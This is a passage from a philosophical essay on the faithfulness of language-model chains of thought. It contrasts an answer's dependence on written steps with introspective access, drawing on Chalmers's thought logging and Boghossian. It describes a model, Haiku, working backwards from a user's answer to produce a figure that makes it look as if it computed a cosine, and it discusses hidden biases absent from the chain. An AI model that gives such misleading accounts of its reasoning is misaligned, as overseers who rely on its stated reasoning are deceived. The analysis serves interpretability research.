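A(x, c) = A(x, c′) for every text c′ of the same length as c

but the answer changes when the text is longer, shorter or missing. The obvious repair is to require dependence on content, so that the answer changes for at least some texts of the same length. This excludes the dots and the three idle sentences.

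But requiring dependence does not exclude everything it should. A model might become more likely to answer "Austin" whenever the word "Texas" appears in its chain, even in the sentence "Dallas is not in Texas". The answer would then depend on a word in the text but not on what the sentence states, which makes the model rather like Boghossian's depressed person. The Catalan program that adds 10 to every number also meets the requirement, since it responds systematically to the content of its list, though not to what a reader would take the numbers to mean.

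A better requirement is that the answer should change in the way the *meaning* of the changed text implies. Replacing "carry the 1" with "carry 0" should lead to 85, not just to some other number. Some of the editing experiments already test this by checking whether a model continues with the result that follows from an altered line. The requirement excludes both the association with Texas and the program's private code.

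The requirement would be too strict if "calls for" meant "logically implies". A model might write "carry the 1", leave it out of the next step, write "3 + 5 = 8" and answer 85. The reasoning is bad, but the text shows what went wrong. Turri's idea of a cognitive trait is useful because such a trait can be a bad habit. It would be enough for the answer to follow from the text by a pattern that the text displays, even if the pattern is invalid.

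This repairs most of the account for written steps, but some problems remain. A model can respond to an edit by reaching the same answer in another way, so an answer that doesn't change may still have depended on the meaning of the original text. Steps that pass can also be incomplete if they leave out a cue that shaped them. And philosophers have no agreed general solution to deviant causal chains. Smithies doubts that one exists, and suggests that philosophers may have to treat inference as a basic notion.

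The problem of deviant causes doesn't favour access over dependence, because reports of internal states can have deviant causes too. For example, Singh and colleagues' rule prints "my activations were altered" when a hidden state gets too large. Anyone who says faithfulness requires access has to explain what the right connection between a state and a report would be, just as Boghossian has to explain how taking one's premises to support a conclusion causes one to draw it in the right way.

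### Four combinations

A system can have access, dependence, both, or neither. The easiest case is when it has both, as when a person concludes from a broken treaty that war is likely, notices what convinced them, and says so. A model would have both if it took its answer from its written steps and also registered internally that it was doing so. Its text would then be faithful by either standard.

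A model could also have access to its computation without its answer depending on the text. Suppose a large model adds by the school method in its hidden states, detects this, and writes it down. Its chain would fail the editing tests for faithfulness, even though it is a true report. Dependence still runs in the other direction, because the text depends on what the model detected. Without that dependence, the model would have access to how it reached its answer but write something else, so access alone doesn't make a statement faithful. Lehrer's lawyer would be like this if he knew that only the cards had convinced him but told the court it was the proof.

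The imagined adder is a case of dependence without access. The human counterpart is someone who does a long sum on paper while thinking about dinner. They may remember nothing about it afterwards, but each line came from the one before, and a different digit would have led to a different total. It would be odd to call the working unfaithful because they were thinking about something else.

Haiku's explanation of its sum probably involves neither introspective access nor functional dependence. *Rationalization, Belief, and Inference*, on The Brains Blog, describes a hiring experiment in which people did something similar. Participants favoured a man over a woman as police chief. When the man had more education than experience, they rated education as more important for the job, and when the woman did, they rated experience as more important. Their stated reasons changed to suit the man, so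 these don't seem to have been their real reasons.

The difficult case is an explanation that happens to be true, although the model wrote it without access to the computation and the text doesn't depend on it. Šekrst imagines such an explanation, which goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin and matches the computation only because training shaped both. It seems better to call this explanation accurate than faithful, even though it might seem to fit the definition of faithful as true to the process. The model could have written the same words after a different computation, so a reader has no reason to trust the next explanation of this kind.

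### Different standards for different kinds of text

These cases suggest that the requirements for faithfulness depend on the text's purpose. A signed contract can be evidence of how two companies reached a deal because it is part of the deal, but a witness must have been in the room or learned what happened in some other reliable way. Similarly, a working step would be faithful if the answer depends on the step's meaning, while an after-the-fact explanation would need introspective access or an equivalent source of information.

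An equivalent source is anything that would have made the explanation different if the process had been different. A model's chain of thought could be one, if the model reread it and its answer had depended on it. An attribution graph that researchers pasted into the prompt could be another. For a computation that leaves no trace in the text, such as Haiku's estimate that the sum was near 92, the source would have to be inside the model unless someone outside supplied it.

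This view makes introspective access largely irrelevant, since it requires only that the answer depend on the working steps and that an explanation depend on the part of the computation it describes. Access is one way to get the second kind of dependence, and perhaps the most useful one, but the view doesn't require it.

A more serious objection is that chains of thought don't divide neatly into steps and explanations. A model may write "I used a calculator" or "the professor's opinion doesn't affect my answer" in the middle of its working. These sentences describe the model's process, so they need a source of information about it, even though they come before the answer. The standard for each sentence therefore has to depend on what that sentence claims.

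A single line can be both a working step and a report of the computation behind it. In the cosine problem, Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer to get the 0.8 it wrote. If its final answer came from that written 0.8, the line would be a genuine working step, but it would still mislead anyone who thought Haiku had calculated a cosine. Text-to-answer dependence shows only how a step affects what follows. A reader who wants to know where the numbers came from needs computation-to-text dependence for working steps as well.

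### What working steps can show about attitudes

People who read a chain of thought often want to know more than how the model got its answer, such as what it believes or is trying to do. In the draft paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that understanding AI systems requires knowing their propositional attitudes, which are attitudes towards a claim, such as belief or desire. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system isn't enough, because it could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The system could also believe a claim, want it to be true or only be supposing it.

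Chalmers challenges researchers to build "thought logging" systems, which would record all of an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. Chains of thought look promising for this because they already consist of sentences, some of which state goals or probabilities. If those sentences accurately reflected the internal reasoning, he writes, the model would in a sense be interpreting itself. But he thinks chains of thought are often unfaithful and probably very incomplete.

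Chalmers adds that chains of thought are useful mainly for systems that reason with them. If a system doesn't use a chain of thought, any chain that people get it to write is "unmoored" from the system, and it is even less clear why the chain should reflect what the system is doing. Researchers could try to train the system to report its internal states accurately, but Chalmers points out that this is the original thought-logging problem again. His point fits the view that working steps and explanations need different standards, because a chain's special value comes from the system using it, so text that the system doesn't use must get its value from something else.

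A model can base beliefs on reasons only if it has beliefs, and whether models do is disputed. Chalmers suggests using a broader category, "generalized propositional attitudes", which doesn't require a mind. A thermostat has such attitudes, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. In this broader sense, a written step could be a model's reason for its answer whether or not the model has a mind.

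However, dependence shows that a claim helped to produce the answer, but not whether the model believed the claim or only supposed it. A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational may begin by supposing that it is rational. Everything after that line depends on the supposition, but the proof ends by showing that it is false. Similarly, when researchers insert a false step and the model follows it to a wrong answer, the answer depends on that step, but the model may have given a different figure whenever it worked the problem out itself.

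Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given time from those a system holds without using, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that in a neural network the active attitudes would be in the hidden states and the others in the weights. A chain of thought could at best record attitudes as they become active. If a model slightly favours men when it recommends job applicants, that preference may never appear as a claim in the chain, even if every claim in the chain helps to produce the recommendation.
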